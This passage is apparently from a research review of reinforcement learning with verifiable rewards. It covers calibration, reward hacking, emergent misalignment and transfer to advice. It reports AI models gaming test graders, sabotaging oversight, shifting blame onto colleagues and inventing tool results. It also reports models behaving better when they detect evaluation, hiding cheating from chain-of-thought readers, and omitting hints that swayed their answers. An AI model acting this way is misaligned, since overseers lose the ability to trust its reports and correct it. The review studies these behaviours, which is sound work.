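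RLCR and the newer methods cut the error to about half of its original level or less in nearly every row. This improvement is less useful than it looks for Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics. Its AUROC on the other questions was 0.54 with either RLCR or RL-ARC, against 0.53 before training. Its Brier scores were 0.28 with RLCR and 0.26 with RL-ARC, both worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% confidence on every question. The model had learned to state lower confidence overall, but it was hardly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A person deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the model to make that distinction.

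Other models did better. In Damani and colleagues' tests, RLCR training on HotpotQA raised AUROC on the other questions from 0.54 to 0.68, with a Brier score of 0.21. When Fan and colleagues trained CREDO on code and tested it on mathematics, it reached an AUROC of 0.86 and a Brier score of 0.14. Code and mathematics are similar in that a model can often find its mistakes by checking its work, which it can't do with an obscure fact it never learned. Even after RLCR, Damani and colleagues' model sometimes gave several incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

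### When reasoning models look better calibrated

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six released reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, built on the same base model, had an ECE of 0.042. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 71.8% and 72.7%.

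Yoon and colleagues credit the thinking that these models do before they answer. Calibration improved steadily as a chain of thought went on, and it got worse when they removed the passages in which the model considered alternatives or backtracked. Non-reasoning models also improved when examples in the prompt led them to think this way. With Qwen3, which can answer with or without thinking, the same model had an ECE of 0.063 on TriviaQA with thinking on and 0.207 with it off. (The tables list identical figures for thinking-mode Qwen3 and for QwQ, a separate model, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.)

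This is compatible with the training experiments because the Qwen3 comparison holds the training fixed and varies how long the model thinks, whereas Damani and colleagues varied the training. Long thinking could improve calibration even if a 1-or-0 reward damages it. Damani and colleagues' plain RLVR model wrote only 92 tokens per HotpotQA response on average, which leaves little room to reconsider an answer. Ma and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both used Qwen3-8B, and Ma and colleagues specify its non-thinking mode. Also, not all six reasoning models got their habits from RLVR, since R1-Distill-Qwen learned by imitating R1's output, which is SFT.

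Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. When Tu and colleagues compared the same two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on harder factual questions, the result reversed. The distilled model had a higher ECE (0.640) than the ordinary one (0.591), and both were right only about 17% of the time. Yoon and colleagues note that R1-Distill-Qwen rarely states a confidence below 55%. This adds little calibration error on questions the model usually gets right, but a lot when it is right one time in six. Requests for advice on obscure topics are closer to the harder questions.

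Among larger models, the evidence suggests that reasoning models are better calibrated. Tu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.496 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.317 for R1. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also found R1 better calibrated than its instruction-tuned counterpart. On factual questions, it found that reasoning SFT worsens calibration and reinforcement learning then restores it. Both papers' results rest partly on R1, whose training also included learned preference rewards, so they can't show that verifiable rewards caused the improvement.

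Longer reasoning can also make models more confident in wrong answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found this on questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned. Moving from the low to the high reasoning setting raised calibration error by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for Anthropic's Claude. The selection of questions explains part of the increase. Any confidence above zero counts as error on a question that a model always gets wrong, and the sample leaves out questions where longer reasoning corrected the answer. Yoon and colleagues' averages include both the questions that longer reasoning corrected and those it did not. When a model starts from a false premise, long and careful-looking reasoning is weak evidence that its answer is right.

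### What a confidence figure could mean for advice

RLCR, RL-ARC and CREDO all require checking whether each training answer is right, so developers can use them only on questions with an answer key. The tests of transfer also require an answer key, which is why they cover trivia, science and code. Any claim that the benefit extends to advice is therefore an extrapolation from questions with checkable answers.

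Some parts of advice turn out right or wrong. "Your landlord will probably accept two months' rent" is a prediction, and a developer could in principle collect outcomes and score it. "You should leave" has no such outcome, and it isn't clear what being right 60% of the time would mean. The experiments train a confidence figure that software reads from a fixed place after the answer, and they don't measure whether the answer's wording becomes more cautious. A model could report 55% in that place and still write three paragraphs of firm recommendation.

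Fan and colleagues suggest extending CREDO to open-ended tasks by having a model grade the answers, since CREDO's training target doesn't have to be 0 or 1. The confidence would then predict the grader's mark. If the grader gives higher marks to answers that sound right, a perfectly calibrated model would be most confident about those answers.

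## Training experiments on reward hacking and wider misconduct

In the experiments on refusal and stated confidence, the grader was usually right about which answers were correct. Graders are less reliable when their test suites have gaps or they check only the final answer, which makes reward hacking possible. The question for unverifiable domains is whether a model that learns to game a grader in code also behaves worse where no program grades it.

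### How often tests reward wrong code

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. For each task, a language model tried to write a fix that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Both models faced the same tests, so tests that catch most wrong fixes from one model may miss many from its successor. Wrong fixes are rarer when models aren't trying to write them. In a sample of rewarded training attempts from an NVIDIA collection, 2.3% were wrong.

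Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether accidental errors of this kind harm training. Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python exercises. Five runs based the reward on the exercises' original tests, about three per exercise, and five others used about 105 tests per exercise. After 400 steps of GRPO, Zhang scored all the runs on new exercises with the larger kind of test set. The runs trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

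The weak tests still rewarded many bugs. Zhang examined all 2,821 attempts that earned a reward but failed the larger set of tests, and confirmed that 48% were wrong. The share of such attempts was as high at the start of training as later, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang takes this as a sign that training selected errors the model already tended to make, rather than teaching it to look for gaps in the tests. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single trick to reinforce.

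*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts of what happens when a grader accepts wrong work. In the first, RLVR works despite the grader's mistakes, and any hacking comes from the model's earlier training. In the second, RLVR amplifies hacking, sometimes from a very low starting rate. Zhang's result fits the first account, but only for small models and short training. Most experiments on wider misconduct use tasks where the second account is more likely to hold, because a few exploits work on almost every task and a model that finds one can keep earning reward with it.

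### Emergent misalignment

The concern that misbehavior learned in coding could spread to other domains comes largely from an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misconduct that appears after training on one narrow kind of misbehavior.

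In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in one domain at a time, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Training on correct answers in the same domains did not cause misalignment.

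Reinforcement learning can also cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced it in the reasoning model o3-mini by training with a grader, itself a language model, that rewarded inaccurate answers. Because the grader's score carries much less information than a full example of bad behavior, they suggest that training activates a general character the model already represents. They compared GPT-4o's internal activations before and after fine-tuning and found a feature that responds to toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Just 200 examples of good behavior were enough to remove the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code.

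Emergent misalignment varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it "far from universal" among 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters.

Harmful preferences can also spread across domains in reward models, the learned graders that developers use where no program can check an answer. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers, labeling the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. Before training, the model never preferred the harmful answer in their test pairs. Afterwards it did so in 97% of legal pairs and 55% of pairs about relationships. Its score on a standard reward-model benchmark fell by only about 5 points, so a developer relying on it could easily miss the problem.

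Except for Puri and Prakash's experiment with a politeness control, all of these experiments directly rewarded harmful or wrong content. It is harder to predict whether training on reward hacking will lead a model to associate it with harm, because the model earns its reward by passing a test, and cheating on a programming exercise hurts nobody.

### OpenAI's test with a reward-hacking o3-mini

Wang and colleagues also tested reward hacking itself. They used two copies of a model from the o3-mini family that had gone through reinforcement learning on the same programming tasks. The copy trained with a weak grader cheated on about 80% of tasks by the end of training, while the copy trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated. They also fine-tuned one GPT-4o model on 6,000 synthetic solutions that cheat the tests and another on solutions that don't, and compared the two.

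All the models scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation. This consists of 44 prompts, and it counts only answers that show an intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts. Since an adviser can fail in quieter ways, the researchers added three sets of questions:

- **Tool deception.** The question requires a tool that the model doesn't have. The model fails if it confidently states an answer anyway.
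- **Oversight sabotage.** The model is pursuing a goal, such as making a system more efficient, and can get further by removing safety checks.
- **Impossible facts.** The question is about events after the model's training data ends, so the model can't know the answer.

The GPT-4o trained on cheating did substantially worse than its honest counterpart on all three. The cheating o3-mini did substantially worse on the first two but not on impossible facts.

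In OpenAI's comparison, tool deception rose during training in the o3-mini run that learned to cheat and fell in the run with a stricter grader. Both runs used the same tasks, so the weaker grader probably caused the extra deception, though the comparison covers only one run of each kind. Yin and colleagues saw invented tool use rise even after training on correctly graded school mathematics. Their model had little prior training in reasoning, which may explain the difference.

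The effects of reward hacking therefore extended beyond code, even though the models scored 0% on the main evaluation. The models did not become malicious, but they became more willing to claim things they couldn't know. Users who ask for advice are more likely to encounter such claims than malicious suggestions, such as robbing a bank.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) also fine-tuned a model on examples, with a less reassuring result. As Puri and Prakash summarize it, the researchers removed all harmful behavior from their examples of reward hacking, and GPT-4.1 still became misaligned. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), describing what appears to be the same study, adds that the habit carried over to new kinds of hacking, while unrelated harmful behavior appeared only in some cases. GPT-4.1 could have become misaligned when OpenAI's GPT-4o did not because of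 differences in the model, the examples or the evaluation. Most of the examples in *School of Reward Hacks* were deliberate demonstrations of hacking, which would be much less concentrated in ordinary training.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replication

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned reward hacking in its production training environments became misaligned on unrelated evaluations. Outsiders can't repeat that experiment because they don't have Claude's weights or the details of its training. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute published a reproduction with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

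The researchers trained two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They used DAPO on competitive programming problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves only about 5% of the time, because a model that can solve the problems honestly has less to gain from cheating. Each environment also contained three exploits that would make the tests pass. For comparison, the researchers trained models in the same way with the exploits disabled.

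The models learned about the exploits in two ways. In the prompted setting, the researchers described the exploits in the instructions and told the model not to use them. In the document setting, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that discussed the exploits, then gave it no hints during reinforcement learning. A configuration mistake produced a third setting that combined the two.

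In the prompted setting, all four models learned to reward hack under most training configurations. After training on documents alone, both Olmo models learned to reward hack in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. In the combined setting, all four models learned it.

To measure wider misconduct, Golechha and colleagues started from Anthropic's six evaluations. The table gives the share of misaligned responses on four of them and the published overall average. The "open questions" come from Betley and colleagues' work, and the "alignment questions" cover topics such as the model's attitude to its own autonomy. The other two are scenarios. One lets the model interfere with a monitoring system, and the other, judging by its name (Frame Colleague), lets it shift blame onto a coworker. The prompted rows are among the most misaligned runs in that setting, while the document rows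 cover every run that learned to hack.

| Setting | Model | Open questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Published average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted | Olmo 7B | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Prompted | Olmo 32B | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| Prompted | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
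| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 5.7% |
| Both | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 71.0% | 14.8% |
| Both | GPT-OSS-20B, run 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

Wider misconduct was much less consistent than hacking. Two runs of Olmo 7B that differed only in their random seed reached 65% and 39% on Frame Colleague. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, barely changed in the prompted setting. In the combined setting it learned to hack, but its average misalignment score fell significantly.

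Of the four, the open questions are closest to ordinary conversation, and no run in the table exceeded 4.4% on them. Most of the misconduct appeared in the two scenarios, where the model acts as an agent and can gain from behaving badly.

### How far to trust the average

One evaluation accounts for most of the highest scores. For the first Olmo 7B run in the document setting, the published average equals the sum of the four scores divided by six:

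(2.5 + 5.5 + 4.0 + 65.0) / 6 = 12.8

Golechha and colleagues say they dropped two of the six evaluations because they didn't suit open models, but judging by the arithmetic, both still seem to count as zeros in the average. Dividing by the four remaining evaluations instead gives 19.3%, and leaving out Frame Colleague as well gives 4.0%. The same run therefore looks either badly or mildly misaligned depending on how the evaluations are averaged. The researchers concede that the average isn't ideal when misalignment doesn't rise on every evaluation.

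The comparison with models that couldn't cheat also weakens the Olmo 7B result. Training without exploits moved that model slightly toward misalignment too, so the increase that reward hacking can explain is smaller than 12.8 points and, for run 1, less clearly significant. Olmo 32B's rise over its baseline was significant. In the prompted setting, the baseline models were trained with a penalty for drifting from the original model, but several of the hacking models were not, so those comparisons mix the effect of cheating with the effect of the penalty.

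A second objection is that the researchers planted the knowledge of the exploits. This matters most in the document setting, because training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised the average misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B. Some of Olmo 32B's final misconduct may therefore come from training on 70,000 texts about reward hacking. Real pretraining data also contains discussions of reward hacking, so planting the knowledge is less artificial than it sounds. The concentration is less realistic, because the researchers didn't mix the documents with ordinary text.

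Judging misconduct is also error-prone. The original language-model judges flagged garbled text, polite deflections, and philosophical discussions of autonomy in which the model rejected self-preservation as misaligned. One question asked for a list of possible actions, and a small model might list every feasible one without recommending any. Golechha and colleagues replaced the judges with a single strict scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, that flags only clear malice, deception or power-seeking. This reduces false alarms, but a strict judge may miss milder failures such as the overconfident answers in OpenAI's test.

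The models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Telling a highly misaligned Olmo 32B that it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to act ethically. The researchers tested only two models and caution that the samples were small. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a scenario is graded or overseen as reinforcement learning progressed, including on alignment evaluations. If this reasoning makes models more careful during tests, the evaluations understate their misconduct elsewhere.

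### Why the models differed

Golechha and colleagues offer several untested explanations for the weak and uneven results. One is that three exploits are few enough to memorize, while greater variety might favor a more general habit, as it does in the toy model of *Physics of RL*. Larger models might also generalize more broadly.

Another explanation is that emergent misalignment occurs when a model moves from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". This requires the model to treat reward hacking as bad and to have a stable idea of itself, and many open models struggle even to name themselves. Claude gets much more training in a consistent character, so the same reward hacking could change it more.

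The drift penalty also changed how the models cheated. With a high penalty, they often kept trying to solve the problem honestly in the chain of thought, then cheated in the final answer. Misalignment was lower in those runs than in runs where the models reasoned openly about cheating. Perhaps the models had memorized the tricks more in the high-penalty runs, which would fit the first explanation, but the pattern comes from only a few runs. A supervisor who reads the chain of thought could miss this kind of cheating altogether.

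*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests the explanation that reward hacking leads to wider misalignment because the model regards cheating as wicked. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. If the explanation is right, this training should help, but it did not protect the model from emergent misalignment. The explanation could still be right if, as the title suggests, the documents implanted only a superficial belief. The reinforcement learning used 103 coding problems with faulty tests. The experiment had four or five runs per condition and a control without exploits, so it guards against chance differences between runs better than most studies in this area.

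### Reward hacking without hints

Some models find exploits without being told about them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The program that gives the reward can be exploited, but a second check, which the model never sees, determines whether it really solved the puzzle. A response counts as reward hacking if it passes the first check but fails the second.

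They trained eight models on this task with RLVR alone. Two, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then gave the resistant models a cold start on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these (roughly 190) cheated, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle and the researchers kept every solution that passed the first check. The models almost never cheated right after the cold start, but cheating rose during the reinforcement learning that followed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, though Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

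The cheating also spread to other coding problems. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, the share of passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model cheated in a different way from the one it had learned on the puzzles, which Khalifa and colleagues take as evidence that it had learned a general disposition to exploit graders. A small language model labeled which solutions were cheating, and its labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human ones. Khalifa and colleagues didn't test for wider misconduct, and they leave open whether the cheating spreads beyond code.

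Other attempts have found hacking harder to elicit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, where reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected, perhaps because Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize it from one problem to another. When the researchers fine-tuned models on examples of hacking, GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily. Golechha and colleagues found little wider misconduct in the GPT-OSS family, so a model that is prone to hacking may not be prone to wider misconduct.

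Reinforcement learning can, however, cause stronger misalignment than fine-tuning on a matched number of examples. Puri and Prakash report that Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) found this when they trained open models with GRPO, using a language model as the grader. The models needed a short warm-up first, but reward signals that looked harmless were enough to cause the misalignment. Because the language model's grades were not a verifiable reward, the result applies more directly to training on advice graded by a model than to training with tests as the reward.

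In *Countdown-Code*, removing the 1.2% of cheating examples before the cold start kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning and gave the highest rate of honest solutions, about 78%. Subtracting part of the reward whenever the model cheated also reduced cheating. With the largest penalty, the model cheated in 15% of its HumanEval solutions, down from 38% without a penalty but still five times the original model's rate.

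## Experiments on whether rigor carries over to advice and other open-ended work

The experiments on refusal, confidence and reward hacking mostly looked for harm. Whether RLVR also makes a model more rigorous outside its own tasks depends on what we mean by rigor. Suppose a tenant asks whether to sign a lease. Someone might call the answer rigorous because

- its steps are correct: the exit fee adds up and each conclusion follows from the clauses;
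- it looks thorough, covering every clause and weighing the alternatives;
- it is candid about its weak points, such as the model not knowing the local law.

An answer can be long and orderly but contain a wrong sum, or be short and correct but ignore a doubtful assumption. Researchers know most about correctness because they can measure it on any question that has an answer key.

### From math and code to law and medicine

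*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) compared 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning, mostly RLVR, with the models they started from. It used 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, law, medicine, finance and checking claims against tables. Fourteen of the 18 had trained on mathematics, code or both, and the other four on finance, chat or instruction following.

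On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points on benchmarks from the domain a model had trained in and fell by 3.19 points on the others. Twelve models got worse outside their training domain, but the changes there ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, with a median loss of about 2.5. Eight models also got worse inside their domain, so failed transfer can't fully explain the losses.

Some of the losses may be due to answer format. After training on financial questions, Fino1-8B fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered with yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would score about 33%, so a score of 3% before training suggests that the scoring program often failed to find an answer in the text.

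Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.18 points on mathematics and 4.77 on code, and models trained only on code gained 9.49 points on code and 15.44 on mathematics. On the legal, medical, financial and fact-checking questions, the scores of models trained on mathematics, code or both fell by 0.27 points on average. Hu and colleagues read this as a failure to generalize, but it also means the models got hardly any worse at such questions on average.

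Released models differ in their algorithms and data as well as their subjects, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using GRPO on 40,000 problems each.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Law, medicine, finance, fact-checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | better | better | worse |
| Code | no consistent gain | better | worse |
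| Other knowledge questions | better | about the same | worse |

The last row is the most surprising because that model got worse at the kind of question it had practiced. Hu and colleagues suggest that these questions vary too much to share a method, whereas most math problems have the same basic structure. A model of this size may also not know the relevant law or medicine, and rewarding right answers doesn't supply missing facts.

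The outcome also depends on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, it gained a statistically significant 1.41 points on the other subjects. That model was not already a reasoning model, so it may have had more to learn from the same problems. Their statement that no model trained on a single domain gained significantly outside it holds for these three runs but not for the Llama run. In the mathematics run, the gap between gains inside and outside the domain widened at first with longer training, then stopped growing.

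### Puzzles that help and mathematics that hurts

Transfer looks much stronger between puzzles. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They used GRPO to train each copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of puzzle and tested it on others, averaging the results over three runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
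| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Algebra | Algorithms | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Algebra | ARC (patterns in grids) | 6.5% | 4.2% |

The gains were smaller on tests from outside the library. After training on the library's mathematical puzzles, the Qwen model rose by 9.7 points on MATH but only 0.5 on GSM8K, and a Llama model of the same size rose by 1.1 and 0.5 points. With standard errors of 0.7 points on MATH and 1.2 on GSM8K, only the 9.7-point gain is clearly larger than noise. Training also rewarded proper formatting, which may explain part of the large gains between categories, since puzzles from one library probably ask for answers in similar ways.

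Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that mathematics training can sharply lower code scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, the number puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues also used. The model's average score on two sets of Python exercises fell from 67.5% to 29.6%, while its average on logic puzzles rose from 9.1% to 21.1%.

The model can probably still program. Another copy, trained on a broader set of math problems, improved from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP. Both are sets of short Python exercises, but Li and colleagues tested MBPP with three worked examples in the prompt and HumanEval with none. A model trained to answer in one fixed template may handle one prompt well and the other badly. Li and colleagues found that a mismatch between the training and test templates severely lowered scores, and they blame rigid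 formats for similar losses after training on code.

Two ordinary features of commercial training, SFT and mixed training data, reduced the damage. The instruction-tuned version of the same model, which had been through SFT, lost only 2 to 7 points on code after mathematics training. After training on both kinds of mathematics together, the base model averaged 64.2% on code, higher than after training on either kind alone.

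Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared six training domains in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, using 1,000 problems from each. Training on questions about tables raised accuracy on simulation tasks by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. Mathematics was among the least transferable domains, although developers rely on it more than any other subject. Training on an even mixture of domains gave better results on every domain tested than training on any single one.

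Yang and colleagues also explain transfer in terms of gradients, the directions in which training pushes a model's parameters. If a small step of size η follows the gradient g₁ from one domain, the training loss on a second domain with gradient g₂ changes by approximately

−η⟨g₁, g₂⟩,

where ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions. The step then helps the second domain. It does nothing if they are perpendicular, and it does harm if they point in opposite directions. When Yang and colleagues favored domains whose gradients agreed with the others, the average over 14 benchmarks rose by up to 2.8 points compared with a method that ignored transfer. In principle, the same measure could predict whether a step of mathematics training improves legal advice. But g₂ comes from a reward, so someone would first have to score the advice.

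### Working habits

Accuracy on short questions may not measure the rigor that matters most in advice, such as reading the whole request and checking the result. The clearest evidence that RLVR can teach such habits comes from long coding tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts for their company, Surge AI. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the work passed. On tasks that changed existing software, the reward was zero if the change broke anything that used to work, even if the model met every new requirement.

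After one pass through the tasks, the model improved on all six outside coding benchmarks. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in real software, it solved 43.4% of tasks, up from 31.0%, and its median number of steps fell from 150 to 98. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects last many hours, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" and not new knowledge about programming. The untrained model's failed attempts on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, passing a median of 86% of the requested checks. It tended to drop a requirement, test only the cases it had already handled, break something that should have stayed intact, or rely on an unchecked assumption. The trained model avoided these errors on the same tasks.

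However, they read pairs of attempts only from tasks that the trained model had newly solved. An attempt that passes every check can't have dropped a tested requirement or broken a tested function, so this selection guarantees some of the contrast between the two models. Comparing them on tasks that both failed would be a fairer test of whether habits changed. The gains on benchmarks with unfamiliar formats are stronger evidence that something general carried over, although the company has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks work.

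Two of these habits would be useful in an adviser. A person who asks for help with a move and mentions that their children can't change schools needs the model to respect that condition throughout the plan. The habit of testing depends more on the setting. A coding model can test its program by running it, but a model that advises someone to accept a job can't test its advice that way. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks raised scores on a coding benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%. That is a transfer between quite different kinds of work, but people seeking advice would care about transfer in the other direction, from code to office work.

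### Chat, writing and planning

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found that open reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics scored below ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They conclude that the skills from RLVR don't generalize well to tasks such as outlining essays, planning meals and writing emails. The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR, because some of the models, including DeepSeek's smaller R1 models, learned by imitating a stronger model's output, and the models hadn't all had the same training in conversation.

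Bhaskar and colleagues then ran a cleaner experiment on a different question, whether a chain of thought helps in open-ended work when training rewards the final response. They kept the long chain of thought from RLVR but replaced the program that checks answers with a reward model trained on human preferences. For each model, they trained a matching one without a chain of thought. Both versions went through SFT on about 6,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash and then reinforcement learning on about 7,500 real user requests.

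The table shows the results for two models already trained as assistants. The chat score is the average of three benchmarks, one of which runs from −100 to 100. PopQA tests knowledge of obscure facts, MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Model and training | Chat | PopQA | MMLU-Redux | IFBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, original | 10.1 | 36.4 | 70.0 | 23.8 |
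| Preference training, no chain of thought | 35.8 | 31.8 | 71.7 | 21.1 |
| Preference training with chain of thought | 44.0 | 34.0 | 70.0 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, original | 23.1 | 22.2 | 75.4 | 28.2 |
| Preference training, no chain of thought | 31.8 | 21.9 | 73.1 | 17.0 |
| Preference training with chain of thought | 39.2 | 22.5 | 71.5 | 20.1 |

The chain of thought added 8.2 points to the chat score for Llama and 7.4 for Qwen. It added 3.3 to 5.8 points in four other matched pairs that started from base models. Reasoning before answering therefore seems to improve open-ended responses, at least as the benchmarks measure them.

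But the other scores hardly changed, and several got worse. Llama's chat score more than quadrupled while it answered slightly fewer obscure questions correctly. It outscored OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on WildBench, 50.4 to 46.2. A good meal plan doesn't depend on obscure facts, so the better scores may reflect better planning, but they may also reflect answers that just look better. Language models judge these benchmarks, and a preference-trained reward model supplied the training signal, so both may favor the same outward signs of quality. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and only someone who knows the subject could tell whether a fuller answer is also sounder.

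### Turning open questions into multiple choice

A method from Baidu uses a reward closer to RLVR's. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, took about 20,000 requests, each with one response that had won a preference comparison and one that had lost. They showed the model both responses in random order and asked which was better. A program then gave a reward of 1 if the model picked the winner and 0 otherwise. In one example, both responses to a request about modern history discussed the September 11, 2001 attacks.

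The model began to give very short responses to everything when it was trained only on these questions. The researchers therefore mixed in a small set of ordinary requests scored by a reward model, with a weight of 0.1. They compared this mixed training with preference training that used a reward model throughout, averaging scores over seven benchmarks of chat, writing and instruction following.

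| Starting model | Preference training | Multiple-choice method | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.47 | 40.76 | +3.29 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.99 | 31.29 | +2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, not a reasoning model | 37.92 | 38.42 | +0.50 |

The paper reports the 8-billion-parameter model's gain as 2.6 in its introduction but 2.30 in its results. A 10.6-point rise on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, accounts for almost half of the largest gain. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.75 when both methods used the same prompts. The extra preference data alone doesn't explain the improvement, because training directly on the same pairs of responses with DPO raised the model's score only from 32.66 to 33.77.

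Zhang and colleagues believe that the model learned to reason by comparing responses, then used that skill to write its own. If so, practice in judging has carried over to writing, which is encouraging for advice. But the program checks only whether the model agrees with a recorded preference. That preference probably favors the more accurate response when the other contains an obvious falsehood. If both are plausible, though, it may reflect tone or length, which makes the reward as fallible as the preferences.

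Zhang and colleagues also report that their model's reasoning was about as long as the preference-trained model's but had more distinct steps per 1,000 words, as counted by a language model. This measures how much reasoning a text appears to contain, and it counts wrong steps the same as right ones.

### Whether the written reasoning gives the real reasons

People who take advice from a reasoning model may read its chain of thought as a record of how it reached its conclusion. In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of how reliable that record is. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 questions with a hint added to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint influenced the answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. For a group of hints that included a claim of unauthorized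 access to the answers, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

The chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader who took length as a sign of care would have trusted the less faithful ones more.

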